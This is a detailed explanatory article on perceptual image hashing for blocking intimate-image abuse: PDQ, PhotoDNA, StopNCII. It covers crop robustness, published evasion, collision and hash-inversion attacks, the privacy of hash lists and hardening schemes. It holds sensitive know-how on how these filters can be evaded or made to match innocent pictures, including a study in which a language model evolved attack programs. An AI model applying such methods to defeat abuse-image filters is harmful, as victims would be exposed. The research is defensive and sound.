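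These comparisons all omit PhotoDNA, the other hash StopNCII lists. McKeown and Buchanan could not readily obtain it, and Kazempourradi and colleagues left it out because Microsoft licenses it only for child safety (StopNCII, which serves adults, evidently has some arrangement). *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2024), which is mainly about deliberate attacks, applied the same thresholds to PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash. Drawing on earlier work, it assumed that many normal edits change less than 10% of the bits and that most distinct pictures differ in more than 30%. But the light crop and the border each change more than 30% of PDQ's bits, so these thresholds are too generous to PDQ and may be no more accurate for PhotoDNA.

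### Catching the crops

Kazempourradi and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of raising the threshold, allowing a thousand times as many false matches per comparison. To filter out the extra false matches, they added a second check that looked for the same points of detail in the upload and the listed original. They ran this with PDQ and a version of DINOv2, a general-purpose neural network from Meta that turns a picture into a long list of numbers.

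| Method and threshold | Altered copies recognised | Unlisted pictures wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|
| PDQ, strict | 49.5% | 1.0% |
| PDQ, loose, with second check | 55.9% | 9.6% |
| DINOv2, strict | 61.2% | 0.7% |
| DINOv2, loose, with second check | 79.3% | 16.4% |

This is a poor tradeoff for PDQ. Recall rises by six points, but mistakes increase nearly tenfold because the hash distance from an original to a deeply cropped copy is no smaller than the distance to an unrelated picture. StopNCII could not run the second check anyway because it does not have the originals.

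Many of the mistakes were near-copies, such as the same artwork on phone cases for different models, even though the closest lookalikes had already been removed. When those lookalikes were left in and counted as false matches, the strict threshold had to be so severe that no method recognised more than 24% of altered copies. The treatment of near-copies affected the results more than the choice of method. On a list of intimate images, near-copies would often be other frames from the same session, and the person who listed one frame would probably be glad to catch the rest. The product figures may therefore overstate how much harm such matches would do.

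A second remedy is to list hashes of several versions of each picture. StopNCII already accepts up to 20 hashes at a time, but the person submitting them has to guess which crops the abuser will make. In the 2023 test, cropping 5% from each edge changed about 83 bits. If the change is roughly proportional to the size of the crop, cropping 2% from each edge is enough to reach the matching limit of 31 bits. Covering crops of up to 20% on each edge, in steps of 4%, would then take 1,296 hashes per picture. Listing a few likely crops, such as the face alone or a square for a profile picture, is more realistic but will catch only copies cropped in nearly the same way.

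The expected number of false matches is the list's length times the false-match rate per comparison. Storing ten versions of every image therefore produces ten times as many, unless the service tightens its threshold to cut that rate tenfold. Doing so lowered DINOv2's recall by four points in the 2026 test. For some 64-bit hashes, no threshold was strict enough, because even an identical hash was not strong enough evidence of a copy.

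Mirrored copies are much easier to catch. A service can hash each upload in all eight combinations of flips and quarter turns and check every hash against the existing list. For PDQ this raised recall from 49.5% to 54.6% without lowering precision. McKeown avoided the extra hashes by comparing odd and even rows and columns separately and taking the better score. This works because mirroring inverts the bits in alternate columns of the hash and leaves the rest unchanged. It raised PDQ's score on mirrored pictures from 0.515 to 1.000, though each comparison took about 50% longer than a plain Hamming distance.

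Plain borders also have a simple fix, which is to trim them before hashing. The ISCC Image-Code, a hash from an international standard for identifying media, does this. It was the only conventional hash to recognise copies with 25% padding, and it recognised all of them. A service using PDQ could trim uploads in the same way and keep its existing list of hashes, but trimming cannot remove an app's buttons and text from a screenshot.

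Methods that have learned to ignore position work best on real crops. After the crop that defeated PDQ, DINOv2 ranked the right original first 91% of the time, and SSCD, a network trained specifically to recognise altered copies, did so 98% of the time. Over all 35 changes at the strict threshold, one version of SSCD recognised 71.2% of copies. The best method in the test, which won a 2021 copy-detection competition, recognised 75.5%.

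The learned methods make different errors from PDQ. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested each method on 1,000 other photographs of products already on the list. The conventional hashes almost never mistook one for the listed photo, and SSCD, which did worst, made that mistake 0.7% of the time. The learned methods were much more likely to match a recoloured version of the listed photo. SSCD did so in 139 of 216 trials, compared with 31 for PDQ. These matches may be errors in a product catalogue, but a woman trying to block a fake image of herself would want the recoloured copy caught.

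Size is a bigger obstacle. DINOv2's fingerprint takes 12,288 bits in the smaller version tested, against 256 for PDQ. Compressed to 256 bits, it recognised 51.9% of copies at the strict threshold, slightly fewer than PDQ with flips and quarter turns. It still ranked the right original first far more often than PDQ (83.2% against 62.3%), but many of those matches were too uncertain to act on.

Dataset builders use the two kinds of method in sequence. *MONET* (2026), an image dataset for training image generators, used pHash to remove about 21.6 million duplicates, then SSCD to find the flipped, heavily cropped and recoloured copies that pHash misses. pHash also wrongly matched different objects centred on white backgrounds, because it records little more than an image's layout.

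A platform could likewise use PDQ first and a learned method for what remains. For StopNCII, this would help only with new cases unless the people who listed the existing 2 million images hashed their files again, and the service has told them they may delete those files. A longer fingerprint may also reveal more about an intimate picture than PDQ's 256 bits do, which matters when many companies hold copies of the list.

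### Videos

StopNCII's matching is much less robust for videos than for photos because it uses MD5, a cryptographic hash. Compressing a video or trimming a second from the start is enough to break the match. The service also warns that a video's hash does not cover its thumbnail, and advises people to take a few screenshots of the video and hash those as photos. A victim of webcam blackmail who has only screenshots can hash them, but that may not stop anyone from posting the video.

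vPDQ, one of Meta's open-source methods for matching video, takes a PDQ hash of frames at regular intervals. Kazempourradi and colleagues ran it at one frame per second. It scores two clips by the share of frames in one whose hashes are within distance 31 of a frame's hash in the other. A trimmed clip keeps most of its frames, so it should still match. Cropping the video or adding a border would make matching less reliable, for the same reasons as with a photo.

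Large companies have adopted incompatible formats for video, which makes a shared list harder to build. For known videos of child sexual abuse, the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children and the technology non-profit Thorn solved this by hashing the videos again. They first converted more than 220,000 videos into formats that Google's and Meta's systems can read. The project had hashed more than 784,000 by the end of 2025, according to Tech Coalition's *Building bridges between hash systems to combat CSAM*. This was possible because the Center had the videos. StopNCII has none, so it couldn't convert its existing list to a better video hash and would have to start a new one.

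## PhotoDNA after the 2026 cryptanalysis

StopNCII also lists photos by their PhotoDNA hashes, which the 2023 and 2026 tests of PDQ did not cover. In 2023 the European Commission described PhotoDNA as the most widely used tool of its kind. Microsoft donated it to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) and gives it free to qualifying companies, non-profits and makers of police forensic software. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, a study of accidental errors in PhotoDNA and Apple's NeuralHash, that Gmail, Facebook, Reddit and Discord use PhotoDNA.

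According to Microsoft's *PhotoDNA FAQ*, the cloud version can be used only to find images of child exploitation, and a third party vets each applicant. For images of adults, Microsoft has tried using StopNCII's list in Bing. Microsoft (2024) told US senators that it had acted on 268,899 images in Bing's index by the end of August that year. Public counts of the list's results are rare, but this one covers a single company and does not separate PhotoDNA matches from PDQ matches.

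Microsoft has never published the PhotoDNA algorithm. Outsiders pieced together an outline from public documents, and a compiled copy leaked in 2021. With that copy, researchers could compute the hashes of as many pictures as they liked, but they could not see the steps in between.

### From pixels to 144 numbers

PhotoDNA is one of the hashes that divide a picture into squares and describe each square with numbers, according to Ofcom's *Perceptual hashing technology*. It records how strongly the brightness changes within each square, which mostly means where the edges are, whereas the simple 25-digit hash described earlier records how bright each square is. In outside reconstructions, PhotoDNA uses 36 squares with four numbers each, for brightness changes to the left, right, up and down.

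That makes 144 numbers, each between 0 and 255, so the hash takes up 144 bytes, the same as a greyscale thumbnail 12 pixels wide and 12 high.

Hamming distance suits binary hashes, but PhotoDNA hashes must be compared by how far apart their numbers are. Researchers usually use Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences at the 144 positions. Microsoft has not disclosed which measure or threshold it uses. Earlier research recommended a Euclidean threshold between 150 and 175. At 150, two matching hashes can differ by 12.5 at every position.

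Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, found that PhotoDNA withstands lossy compression but copes poorly with cropping. Cropping is also PDQ's main weakness with everyday copies. In both systems, a crop shifts the picture under the grid.

### A description that gives the same hashes

*White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, March 2026) gave the first mathematical description of the algorithm, called Alleged PhotoDNA. It produced the same hashes as PhotoDNA for a large database of test images, though the two could still differ on some unusual picture. The researchers also tested their attacks on PhotoDNA itself, so the results do not depend on the description being perfect.

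The description shows that PhotoDNA is piecewise linear. Within certain limits, each of the 144 numbers changes in proportion to changes in the pixels. If brightening a pixel by one step raises a number by 0.2, brightening it by two steps raises the number by 0.4, and the effects of changing several pixels add up. Finding a picture with a given hash is then much like solving 144 equations in which every pixel is an unknown. A photo with a million pixels allows an enormous number of solutions, and an attacker can look for the one closest to a picture of their choosing. The researchers did this with quadratic programming, a standard mathematical technique for such problems. Designers of cryptographic hashes include steps to break this proportionality.

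PhotoDNA is also differentiable, so an attacker can calculate how a small change to any pixel will affect the hash, whereas someone who can only query the function has to find this out by trial and error. PDQ is slightly harder to attack this way because its last step turns weights into 1s and 0s, which most small changes to a picture don't alter.

The third weakness is that PhotoDNA uses only the sum of each pixel's red, green and blue values, so a strong red and a medium grey can count as the same. An attacker can therefore adjust colours to make a doctored picture look better without changing its hash. Some recoloured copies also match the original perfectly. PhotoDNA does not detect a figure at all if it differs from its background in colour but not in this sum.

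Deryck and colleagues add that pictures whose hash is all zeroes are trivial to find. A blank picture is presumably one, since it has no edges. These pictures all match one another exactly, so if one got onto a service's list, the service would flag the rest. A service using PhotoDNA would need a filter like PDQ's quality score to exclude them.

### Four attacks

The researchers exploited these weaknesses in four kinds of attack, which they tested on a large and varied set of images. Success rates were at or near 100%, and the attacks took seconds or minutes on a personal laptop.

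| Attack | What the attacker gets | Quality of the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | A copy whose hash is far from the original's | Looks identical to the original |
| Exact collision | Two different pictures with the same hash | Visually acceptable, and better if a near match is enough |
| Second preimage | A new picture with the same hash as a given one | Visually acceptable, and better if a near match is enough |
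| Hash inversion | A picture recovered from the hash alone | Rough shapes |

In *Squint Hard Enough*, presented in 2023, Prokos, Fendley and colleagues had already attacked PhotoDNA and PDQ with both evasion and second preimages, but the hashes of their doctored pictures only came near the target. Deryck and colleagues say that earlier attacks took hours on parallel machines.

Exact matches are harder to defend against than near matches. A service can exclude near matches by lowering its threshold, though it will then miss more real copies. Two pictures with the same hash are at distance zero, so they match at any threshold.

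Evasion is the most direct problem for someone whose photo is on a list. Suppose the woman from the staff page has added the fake that Grok made of her to StopNCII's list, and the man who asked for it wants to post it again. He already has the picture, so he doesn't need access to the list. If he alters the picture in this way, its PhotoDNA hash moves far from the listed one, and a threshold loose enough to catch it would also catch many unrelated pictures. If the service also checked PDQ, he would have to evade that too, which Prokos and colleagues showed is possible.

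Collisions and second preimages instead make an innocent picture match. Deryck and colleagues say it is easy to incriminate someone by sending them a harmless picture whose hash is close to that of illegal material. The attacker needs a target hash. Organisations that keep lists of child abuse material guard them closely, but anyone who holds a listed image can compute its hash.

Preneel's lecture slides, *The Ongoing Crypto Wars* (2026), describe a variant in which an attacker gets the list to include an image whose hash is close to that of a picture other people are likely to send. This is most dangerous where staff examine images before listing them, because a doctored abusive image would pass the examination and then cause the harmless picture to be flagged.

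StopNCII never sees the pictures people list, so someone who wanted to suppress a politician's press photo could list it directly, without any cryptanalysis. The platform's review after a match protects the press photo. Deliberate false matches could still hurt a victim indirectly, if an abuser posted harmless pictures that matched her entry until moderators came to distrust it. There seems to be no known case of this.

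### Mistakes nobody engineered

To look for false matches, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel compared the PhotoDNA hashes of every pair among 202,599 unaltered photos of celebrities' faces. At a threshold of 150, one pair of clearly different photos matched, with a distance of 144. At 175, there were 32 such pairs. Earlier research had reported no false matches below 200. An equally large set of photos without people produced no false matches.

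PhotoDNA's false match rate is usually given as one in 50 billion. The European Commission repeated this figure in 2023, but Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced it to a 2019 report by Hany Farid, the Dartmouth computer scientist who developed PhotoDNA with Microsoft. The report did not explain how he arrived at it. The celebrity photos form about 20.5 billion pairs. If Farid's figure refers to single comparisons, one false match among these pairs does not contradict it, because a single match could easily be luck. At a threshold of 175, however, the rate is about one in 640 million, nearly 80 times the claimed rate.

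Such rates add up when each upload is compared with a whole list. If the uploads and the listed pictures all resembled those celebrity portraits, roughly one upload in 10,000 would falsely match one of StopNCII's 2 million images at a threshold of 150, and about one in 320 at 175. Real pictures vary much more, so the actual rates should be well below these, but nobody outside the companies seems to have measured them.

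The study also tested PhotoDNA on 4,629 celebrity photos that the researchers judged to be duplicates or near-duplicates. PhotoDNA missed 24% at a threshold of 150 and 18% at 175, whereas earlier studies had claimed miss rates below 1%. The near-duplicates included separate shots of a person in almost the same pose, so the share of true copies missed is probably lower.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel confirm that their PhotoDNA results hold for the version in use today.

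### What a listed hash gives away

The fourth attack concerns people who have submitted hashes of their images to StopNCII. If hashes reveal something about the pictures, then a list of 2 million hashes is itself sensitive, and every participating company has access to it.

In *Inverting PhotoDNA*, an early demonstration from 2021, Athalye trained a neural network on pairs of pictures and hashes until it could turn a new hash into a picture 100 pixels square. Viewers could make out rough body shapes and faces. A 2019 study in collaboration with Microsoft had found PhotoDNA resistant to a less ambitious attack, in which software tries to work out from the hash what kind of picture it came from.

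A trained network fills in missing detail based on its training images. Athalye found that one trained on celebrity portraits tended to produce faces even when the original had none. The networks also added colours, although PhotoDNA discards colour information. A clear face in a reconstructed image may therefore not be that of the person in the original.

Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues extended the attack to PDQ and NeuralHash in *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024). They trained their networks on only 1,000 celebrity photos, in about 86 hours on a graphics card from 2015. Their reconstructions show hair length, face shape and some of the background. They scored each reconstruction by hashing it and its original again with three hashes, including aHash, a simple brightness hash, and counting the matching bits.

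| Hash the picture came from | Average agreement by aHash | By PDQ | By NeuralHash |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA (1,152 bits) | 87% | 61% | 74% |
| PDQ (256 bits) | 66% | 55% | 60% |
| NeuralHash (96 bits) | 71% | 53% | 73% |

The hashes of two unrelated photos agree on about half their bits, so Hawkes and colleagues are wrong to argue that even 50% agreement means half the picture's features were recovered. Celebrity portraits probably agree on more, because they share a layout. The reconstructions from PDQ hashes scored 55% by PDQ's own measure, so they are barely closer to the originals than unrelated photos would be. The best reached only 70%, and a PDQ match needs 88%.

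PhotoDNA's figures are higher than PDQ's in every column, as expected of a hash with more than four times as many bits. In the 2026 attack, Deryck and colleagues recovered rough shapes with the same optimisation techniques that they used for collisions, so the shapes come from the hash and not from faces a neural network learned in training.

In 2024, Madden and colleagues found that PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash all held up well against inversion and black-box evasion, which they attributed partly to random variation in the hashes. They probably disagree with Hawkes and colleagues mostly about what counts as successful inversion. The hashes look robust if an attacker must recover a close copy, but not if any leak from an intimate picture counts. On evasion, Madden and colleagues tested attackers who could only query the function, whereas Deryck and colleagues worked from a full description.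 Both results can be right, but since March 2026 only attackers with the full description matter much for PhotoDNA.

A thief who copied the list would get many blurred outlines with no names attached. Some might show a pose or the layout of a room, and someone who already knew the picture might recognise it, but a stranger probably could not identify anyone.

A simpler attack doesn't require inverting the hashes. Anyone who has the list and a particular photo can hash the photo and look it up. An abusive man with access to the list could find out whether his former partner had reported a picture he holds. He might learn the same without the list by uploading the picture to a participating platform and seeing whether it stays up.

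Organisations make different promises about what hashes reveal. NCMEC's Take It Down assured users that nobody could recreate their images from the hashes. Hawkes and colleagues wrote to NCMEC twice in the second half of 2023 to say that their results contradicted this, and had received no reply when they published. Microsoft's product page describes a PhotoDNA hash as "not reversible". *How StopNCII.org Works* is more careful. It correctly says that only the hash leaves the device, but a user could easily take this to mean that no information about the image does.

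Hawkes and colleagues advise people to list a picture only if it is already online or they have serious reason to think that someone will soon upload it to a participating platform. That seems sensible for intimate pictures. For a woman facing blackmail, the chance of stopping the upload easily outweighs the risk that somebody steals the list and sees an outline of the picture. Someone who lists a whole private album as a precaution gains less. The risk matters little for a public staff portrait, because the hash reveals less than the employer's website does.

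In 2024 Hawkes and colleagues also proposed private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two parties compare lists and learn only which entries they share. A platform would see the hashes of pictures it already holds, but not the hashes of unpublished pictures. However, platforms hold billions of pictures, and standard versions of the method are slow at that scale. Hawkes and colleagues knew of no version suited to a small list from users, a huge list from a platform and a third organisation in between, and they left its design for future work.

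### Microsoft's answer and the value of secrecy

The researchers told Microsoft about the attacks in October 2025, five months before they published. According to Preneel's slides, Microsoft replied that the behaviour "does not constitute a security vulnerability". The company said the issues were known limitations of perceptual hashing and that such systems are "not intended to provide cryptographic security guarantees".

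It is reasonable to call evasion and collisions known limitations, since anyone familiar with the field would expect them. That description is harder to defend for inversion, because Microsoft's website still carried the "not reversible" promise on 26 April 2026, seven weeks after the paper came out.

Microsoft confirmed that at least some of the attacks work on the deployed version of PhotoDNA, according to the security news site CyberInsider. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel describe their talks with the company as constructive and aimed at fixing the shortcomings they found. Microsoft does not appear to have announced a revised PhotoDNA. A new version would not help StopNCII's existing entries, since the service has no pictures to hash again.

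Defenders of PhotoDNA also argue that an attacker needs the function or the hash list. This no longer offers much protection against evasion, because the function has been in circulation since 2021 and the abuser already has the picture. The argument is stronger for inversion, where the attacker needs the hashes.

Another is that platforms do not rely on PhotoDNA alone. Human reviewers check matches, which should clear most innocent pictures, but they do not see a doctored copy that produced no match, so other automatic checks have to catch it. Microsoft's *How we use Technology to detect harmful content* calls the company's approach multi-layered, but the two hashes it names are PhotoDNA and MD5, and MD5 cannot recognise an altered copy. A classifier might detect that a picture is sexual, but it could not tell that the woman in it had asked for its removal.

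The most convincing reply is that most people who re-upload a picture don't try to evade detection. They save it and post it, perhaps after cropping it, and PhotoDNA will recognise many of those copies however easy it is to fool on purpose. No study seems to have measured how many uploaders do try. For now, cropping probably makes PhotoDNA miss more copies than cryptanalysis does. That could change, because an attack that runs in seconds on a laptop is much easier to build into an app than one that needs hours on several machines.

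Secrecy did delay this kind of analysis, but Preneel notes that it fails as a defence once the function runs on users' devices. Services for victims have the same problem. Hawkes and colleagues found the PDQ code in Take It Down's web page. The code has to be there for victims to hash their pictures without uploading them, so a service that works this way cannot keep its hash function secret. For PDQ this reveals nothing secret, since Meta published it anyway.

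For most of PhotoDNA's history, secrecy also prevented outsiders from checking claims about it, such as the one-in-50-billion figure.

*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Targeted Black-Box Attacks on Perceptual Hash Algorithms* (Krylov, 2026) describes attacks that need no knowledge of a hash's internal design. In the December 2026 open letter *Concerns of scientists and researchers Regarding the Proposed Detection Measures*, 594 signatories cite the PhotoDNA research in opposing the scanning of private messages in the EU, and write that attackers could direct false accusations at hundreds of thousands of users. Preneel and Leblanc-Albarel are among those behind the letter, so it is not independent support for their findings.

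## Attacks on perceptual hashes and the attempts to harden them

The 2026 attacks on PhotoDNA relied on a full description of the algorithm. An attacker who can only run a hash function and read the result has less information, and researchers disagree about how often attacks succeed under that limit. Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021), in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, evaded PDQ and four simpler hashes with more than 99.9% of the photos they tried. Madden and colleagues ran a similar attack in 2024 and evaded PDQ at most 1% of the time.

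### Five thousand queries or eight million

The two attacks work similarly. A program makes many slightly altered copies of a photo, hashes them and finds which alterations move the hash away from the original's. It then changes the photo in that direction and repeats the process. Jain and colleagues began with a very low cap on the total change and raised it whenever progress stalled, so difficult photos ended up more heavily altered and the attack rarely failed. Madden and colleagues first moved the hash far enough away without regard to the photo's appearance, then used the remaining queries to restore that appearance.

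Both teams measured the damage as the typical change (root mean square) per colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of 0.10 is about 26 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

| | Jain and colleagues | Madden and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Photos attacked for each hash | Ten samples of 1,000 | 100 |
| Queries allowed per photo | Up to 8 million | 5,000 |
| Limit on the change per colour value | None | 0.10 |
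| PDQ bits that had to change | 70 to 90 of 256 | 77 of 256 |
| Photos that evaded PDQ | 100% | At most 1% |

The limit on damage explains part of the gap between the two studies. When Jain and colleagues required the hash to change by more than 90 bits, 73.4% of the altered photos stayed within 0.10. The rest of the gap, from 73% down to 1%, comes mostly from the number of queries, though the two programs also differ in detail. The required change in the hash is about the same in both studies, so it cannot explain the gap.

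Madden and colleagues call their limits realistic, but they also say that slow copies of the hash software restricted how many queries they could run. A limit of 5,000 queries makes sense where a company hashes uploads on its own servers and can notice someone submitting the same photo thousands of times. Such a server would not reveal the hash either, so an attacker would know less than either team assumed. The limit makes little sense for PDQ, because Meta has published the code and anyone can run it on their own computer. Jain and colleagues' attack needed a few hundred rounds for most photos, which amounts to a few hundred thousand queries.

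Requiring 30% of the bits to change also makes PDQ look stronger than it is in use, since Meta's matching threshold is only 12%. Within the same 5,000 queries, the best attack changed at least 10% of PDQ's bits in 64% of photos and at least 20% in 10% of photos. Against a service using Meta's threshold, it would therefore succeed on between 10% and 64% of photos.

Their general conclusion that the three hashes are robust conflicts with their result for PhotoDNA, which they evaded with 92% of photos. It is hard to tell what that figure means in practice, because they compared hashes by counting differing bits. When one of PhotoDNA's numbers goes from 127 to 128, all eight of its bits flip, even though the number has barely changed.

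An ordinary photo filter did better than the attack. When Madden and colleagues added a vignette, which darkens the corners, to 1,000 photos, at least a fifth of the PDQ hash's bits changed in 67% of them. StopNCII's warning about filters is therefore correct for vignettes.

It is also unclear how bad a change of 0.10 looks. Jain and colleagues describe it as very small. Sun and colleagues tested three attack strengths, the middle of which also works out to 0.10, but pictures attacked at that strength scored only 0.33 on a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 means unchanged. The kind of change probably matters, since smooth shading is less conspicuous than grain. An abuser may not care much, because a grainy fake of the woman from the staff page can still humiliate her.

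### Three simple remedies

Loosening the matching threshold to counter the attack would produce many false matches. Jain and colleagues estimated how many for WhatsApp, whose users shared 4.5 billion images a day in 2017. With 100,000 listed pictures and a PDQ threshold of 70, about a million unrelated images would match every day. At a threshold of 90, 1.6 billion would match, and the attack would still work.

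A service could instead list the altered copies it finds. To test this, Jain and colleagues attacked each of 100 photos 50 times from different random starting points. The hashes of the resulting copies differed from one another by about the matching threshold, so listing one copy would usually not catch another.

Madden and colleagues propose flipping some of the hash's bits at random, which makes it harder for an attacker to tell whether a change to the photo helped it evade a match. With a tenth of the bits flipped, evasion of PhotoDNA fell from 92% to 27%, and evasion of NeuralHash from 28% to 2%. They did not measure the effect on ordinary copies. A tenth of a PDQ hash is 26 bits, and Meta's threshold allows a difference of 31. A thumbnail copy usually differs from its original by about 18 bits. With the random flips it would differ by about 40, so a service using that threshold would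 miss it. An attacker with their own copy of PDQ can leave out the flips while preparing the photo.

### Faster attacks in 2025 and 2026

In *Atkscopes*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) say that earlier attacks were slow partly because they changed individual pixels. Their attack makes changes at the scale the hash measures, which is the whole picture for PDQ and a patch for PhotoDNA. It evaded pHash, PDQ, PhotoDNA and NeuralHash with all 50 photos they tried. They used full knowledge of NeuralHash's network but only queries for the other three hashes.

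The altered photos kept their content, though to differing degrees. Zhang and colleagues scored the visible difference with LPIPS, a neural-network measure that is 0 for identical pictures. When they kept pixel changes small, the average score was 0.19 for NeuralHash, 0.22 for pHash, 0.23 for PhotoDNA and 0.49 for PDQ. PDQ is more resistant in that an attacker has to degrade the picture more.

Part of that resistance comes from how the test set its thresholds. Zhang and colleagues set each one at the distance between the two most similar hashes among 157 different photos, which for PDQ was 92 bits. That is about three times Meta's recommended threshold of 31, so evading a service that follows Meta's recommendation should need a much smaller change.

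The high threshold makes evasion harder but collisions easier, where the attacker alters an innocent picture to match a listed one. AtkScopes produced a PDQ match for all 50 pairs of photos it tested, but the altered pictures were about 91 bits from their targets, so a service with a threshold of 31 would not flag them. The PhotoDNA result is more worrying, because every attempt still succeeded when Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with a stricter threshold, equivalent to an average difference of 12.5 at each of the hash's 144 numbers. Each attempt took about half an hour on a desktop processor, while the 2023 attack by Prokos and colleagues needed four hours on a graphics card and succeeded 90% of the time. The faster attack changed the pictures about twice as much.

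In July 2026 Krylov and four co-authors automated the design of such attacks. A language model repeatedly rewrote attack programs, and an evolutionary search kept those that scored best on a combination of success rate, number of queries and damage to the picture. The programs again tried to make one picture match another, using 30 pairs and no knowledge of how the hashes work. The best programs improved on the best hand-tuned starting program by 41% for NeuralHash, 38% for PDQ, 34% for pHash and 8% for PhotoDNA. These percentages are gains in the combined score, not in the success rate. The programs also matched or beat the success rates of earlier methods with substantially fewer queries, which weakens any defence that depends on attackers running out of queries.

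Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found several pairs of clearly different, unaltered face photos with the same NeuralHash after about 65,000 hash computations. Finding a collision in an ideal 96-bit hash would take about 280 trillion.

### Training a hash with a proof

Researchers have tried to harden learned hashes by adversarial training, which means training the network on attacked pictures. Singhi, Gupta and Struppek (2025) trained DINOHash this way on top of Meta's DINOv2 and describe it as resistant to adversarial attack. Sun and colleagues, attacking with full knowledge of the network, evaded it every time. Even their smallest attack was strong, at 0.045 per colour value, so DINOHash may withstand gentler ones.

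Certified robustness is a proof that no change below a stated size can break a match, whatever method the attacker uses. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CertPHash*, built the first perceptual hash with such a proof. They trained a neural network to imitate the hashes of PDQ or PhotoDNA, penalising it when an attacker could push a picture's hash too far from the original, when an attacker could bring the hashes of different pictures too close together, and when internal instability would make the proof too loose to be useful.

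The proof follows a range of possible inputs through the network. Yang and colleagues give a toy network that multiplies its input by 2, then by 3, then by 4, replacing any negative result with zero after each of the first two steps. If an attacker can set the input anywhere from -1 to 2, the first step gives a range of -2 to 4, which becomes 0 to 4. The second gives 0 to 12 and the third 0 to 48. An original input of 1 gives 24, so no permitted change can move the output by more than 24, and the match is safe if the matching threshold is 24 or more. With a threshold of 20, the method gives no guarantee, even if no real attack exists.

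The table shows the share of test photos for which Yang and colleagues could prove that evasion is impossible if the attacker changes each colour value by at most the stated number of steps out of 255. All three networks imitate PhotoDNA.

| Largest change | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | CertPHash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 97.4% | 99.96% | 100% |
| 2 steps | 57.3% | 97.4% | 100% |
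| 4 steps | 0% | 40.7% | 100% |
| 8 steps | 0% | 0.01% | 100% |

An attack can fail even when no proof rules it out. When Yang and colleagues attacked the networks with a typical change of about 8.5 steps, they evaded the ordinary network with 89% of photos, the adversarially trained one with 69% and CertPHash with 1%.

CertPHash also handled everyday changes better than the hashes in use. Across 16 kinds of change, such as rotation, cropping and compression, it averaged 0.98 for telling true copies from unrelated pictures, where 0.5 is guessing. PDQ averaged 0.92, PhotoDNA 0.93 and NeuralHash 0.84. In a test with explicit images and ordinary portraits, CertPHash averaged 0.91 and NeuralHash 0.80, though CertPHash scored only about 0.76 on mirrored copies. Even 0.98 is less reassuring for a long list, because it means that, on average, about 2% of unrelated pictures lie closer to the original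 than the altered copy does. On a list of 2 million, that is about 40,000 entries.

All the photos were only 64 pixels square. Yang and colleagues certified about 95% of pictures against collisions, but these were only handwritten digits, because the method could not handle a larger network.

Sun and colleagues later tested two hashes of this type on photographs. The one based on PhotoDNA matched 5.9% of unrelated pairs. At that rate, each upload checked against StopNCII's list would produce 118,000 false matches. The one based on PDQ matched every unrelated pair. The single threshold Sun and colleagues used for all the hashes they tested may not suit these two. Yang and colleagues had also trained their PDQ imitation on the digits, which may explain why the PDQ-based hash could not tell photographs apart.

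A service that adopted CertPHash would have to start a new list of hashes. Jiang, Sun and colleagues propose RD-PHash, a modification of PDQ and other existing hashes that use the same wave patterns. Their slides, *RD-PHash*, report that it withstood attacks better than CertPHash, but it does not yet have a proof of robustness.

### DualShield: a vote and a head start

DualShield, which Sun and colleagues published in August 2026, leaves the hash function alone and changes what happens around it. It has two parts.

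The first defense changes the photo before anyone publishes it. A program adjusts the pixels by at most 16 steps out of 255, so that slightly altered copies match the photo more securely while unrelated pictures still do not match. The owner publishes only this hardened version, and the service lists it. Anyone who later downloads the photo starts from a picture that is harder to change into one that no longer matches.

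The second part happens when someone uploads a picture. The service adds random noise to the upload and to the listed picture, hashes both and checks whether they match. It repeats this with fresh noise each time and uses the majority result. A carefully tuned change often avoids a match only by putting the picture just beyond the threshold, and the noise brings many of the copies back within it.

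Sun and colleagues tested this on eight learned hashes, at typical changes of about 0.045, 0.10 and 0.20 per colour value. On average, the vote alone cut white-box evasion from 98.6% to 43.8%, and adding hardening brought it down to 11.8%. Black-box evasion fell from 20.6% to 18.0% with the vote alone and to 1.3% with both.

These averages include the hash that matches every pair, whose perfect score after the defence is meaningless. Without that hash, white-box evasion still falls from 99.2% to 13.5% and black-box evasion from 23.5% to 1.5%, so the improvement is real. But the black-box attackers had only 1,500 queries each, even fewer than Madden and colleagues allowed. The white-box attack may also have been weaker than it could be, because Sun and colleagues do not say that it averaged over the service's random noise, which is a standard way to attack such a vote.

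White-box attackers allowed the largest image changes still evaded the fully protected NeuralHash 60% of the time and another hash, SimDINO, 98% of the time, but those changes visibly degraded the pictures.

The table shows the other seven hashes, with evasion averaged over the three attack strengths. The last two columns give the share of copies missed after a light crop that keeps 90% of each side.

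| Hash | White-box evasion, vote only | With vote and hardening | Crops missed, unprotected | Crops missed, with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash | 71.3% | 20.6% | 0% | 26.7% |
| DINOHash | 53.1% | 14.0% | 1.3% | 6.4% |
| HybridHash | 21.9% | 1.0% | 0% | 2.0% |
| SSCD | 79.9% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 79.3% |
| SimDINO | 83.6% | 43.7% | 0.7% | 22.9% |
| ViT2Hash | 40.7% | 12.0% | 0.7% | 12.2% |
| CertPHash (PhotoDNA version) | 0% | 0% | 0.7% | 1.3% |

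SSCD was one of the best methods for recognising deep crops in the 2026 product-photo test, but when hardened with DualShield it misses four out of five light crops. It also misses 69% of copies rotated by two degrees, up from 1.3%. Hardening SSCD this way could be a bad choice for a service trying to keep a known fake offline, because people who simply crop the image probably far outnumber white-box attackers. HybridHash is a much better candidate for DualShield, with almost no loss on crops.

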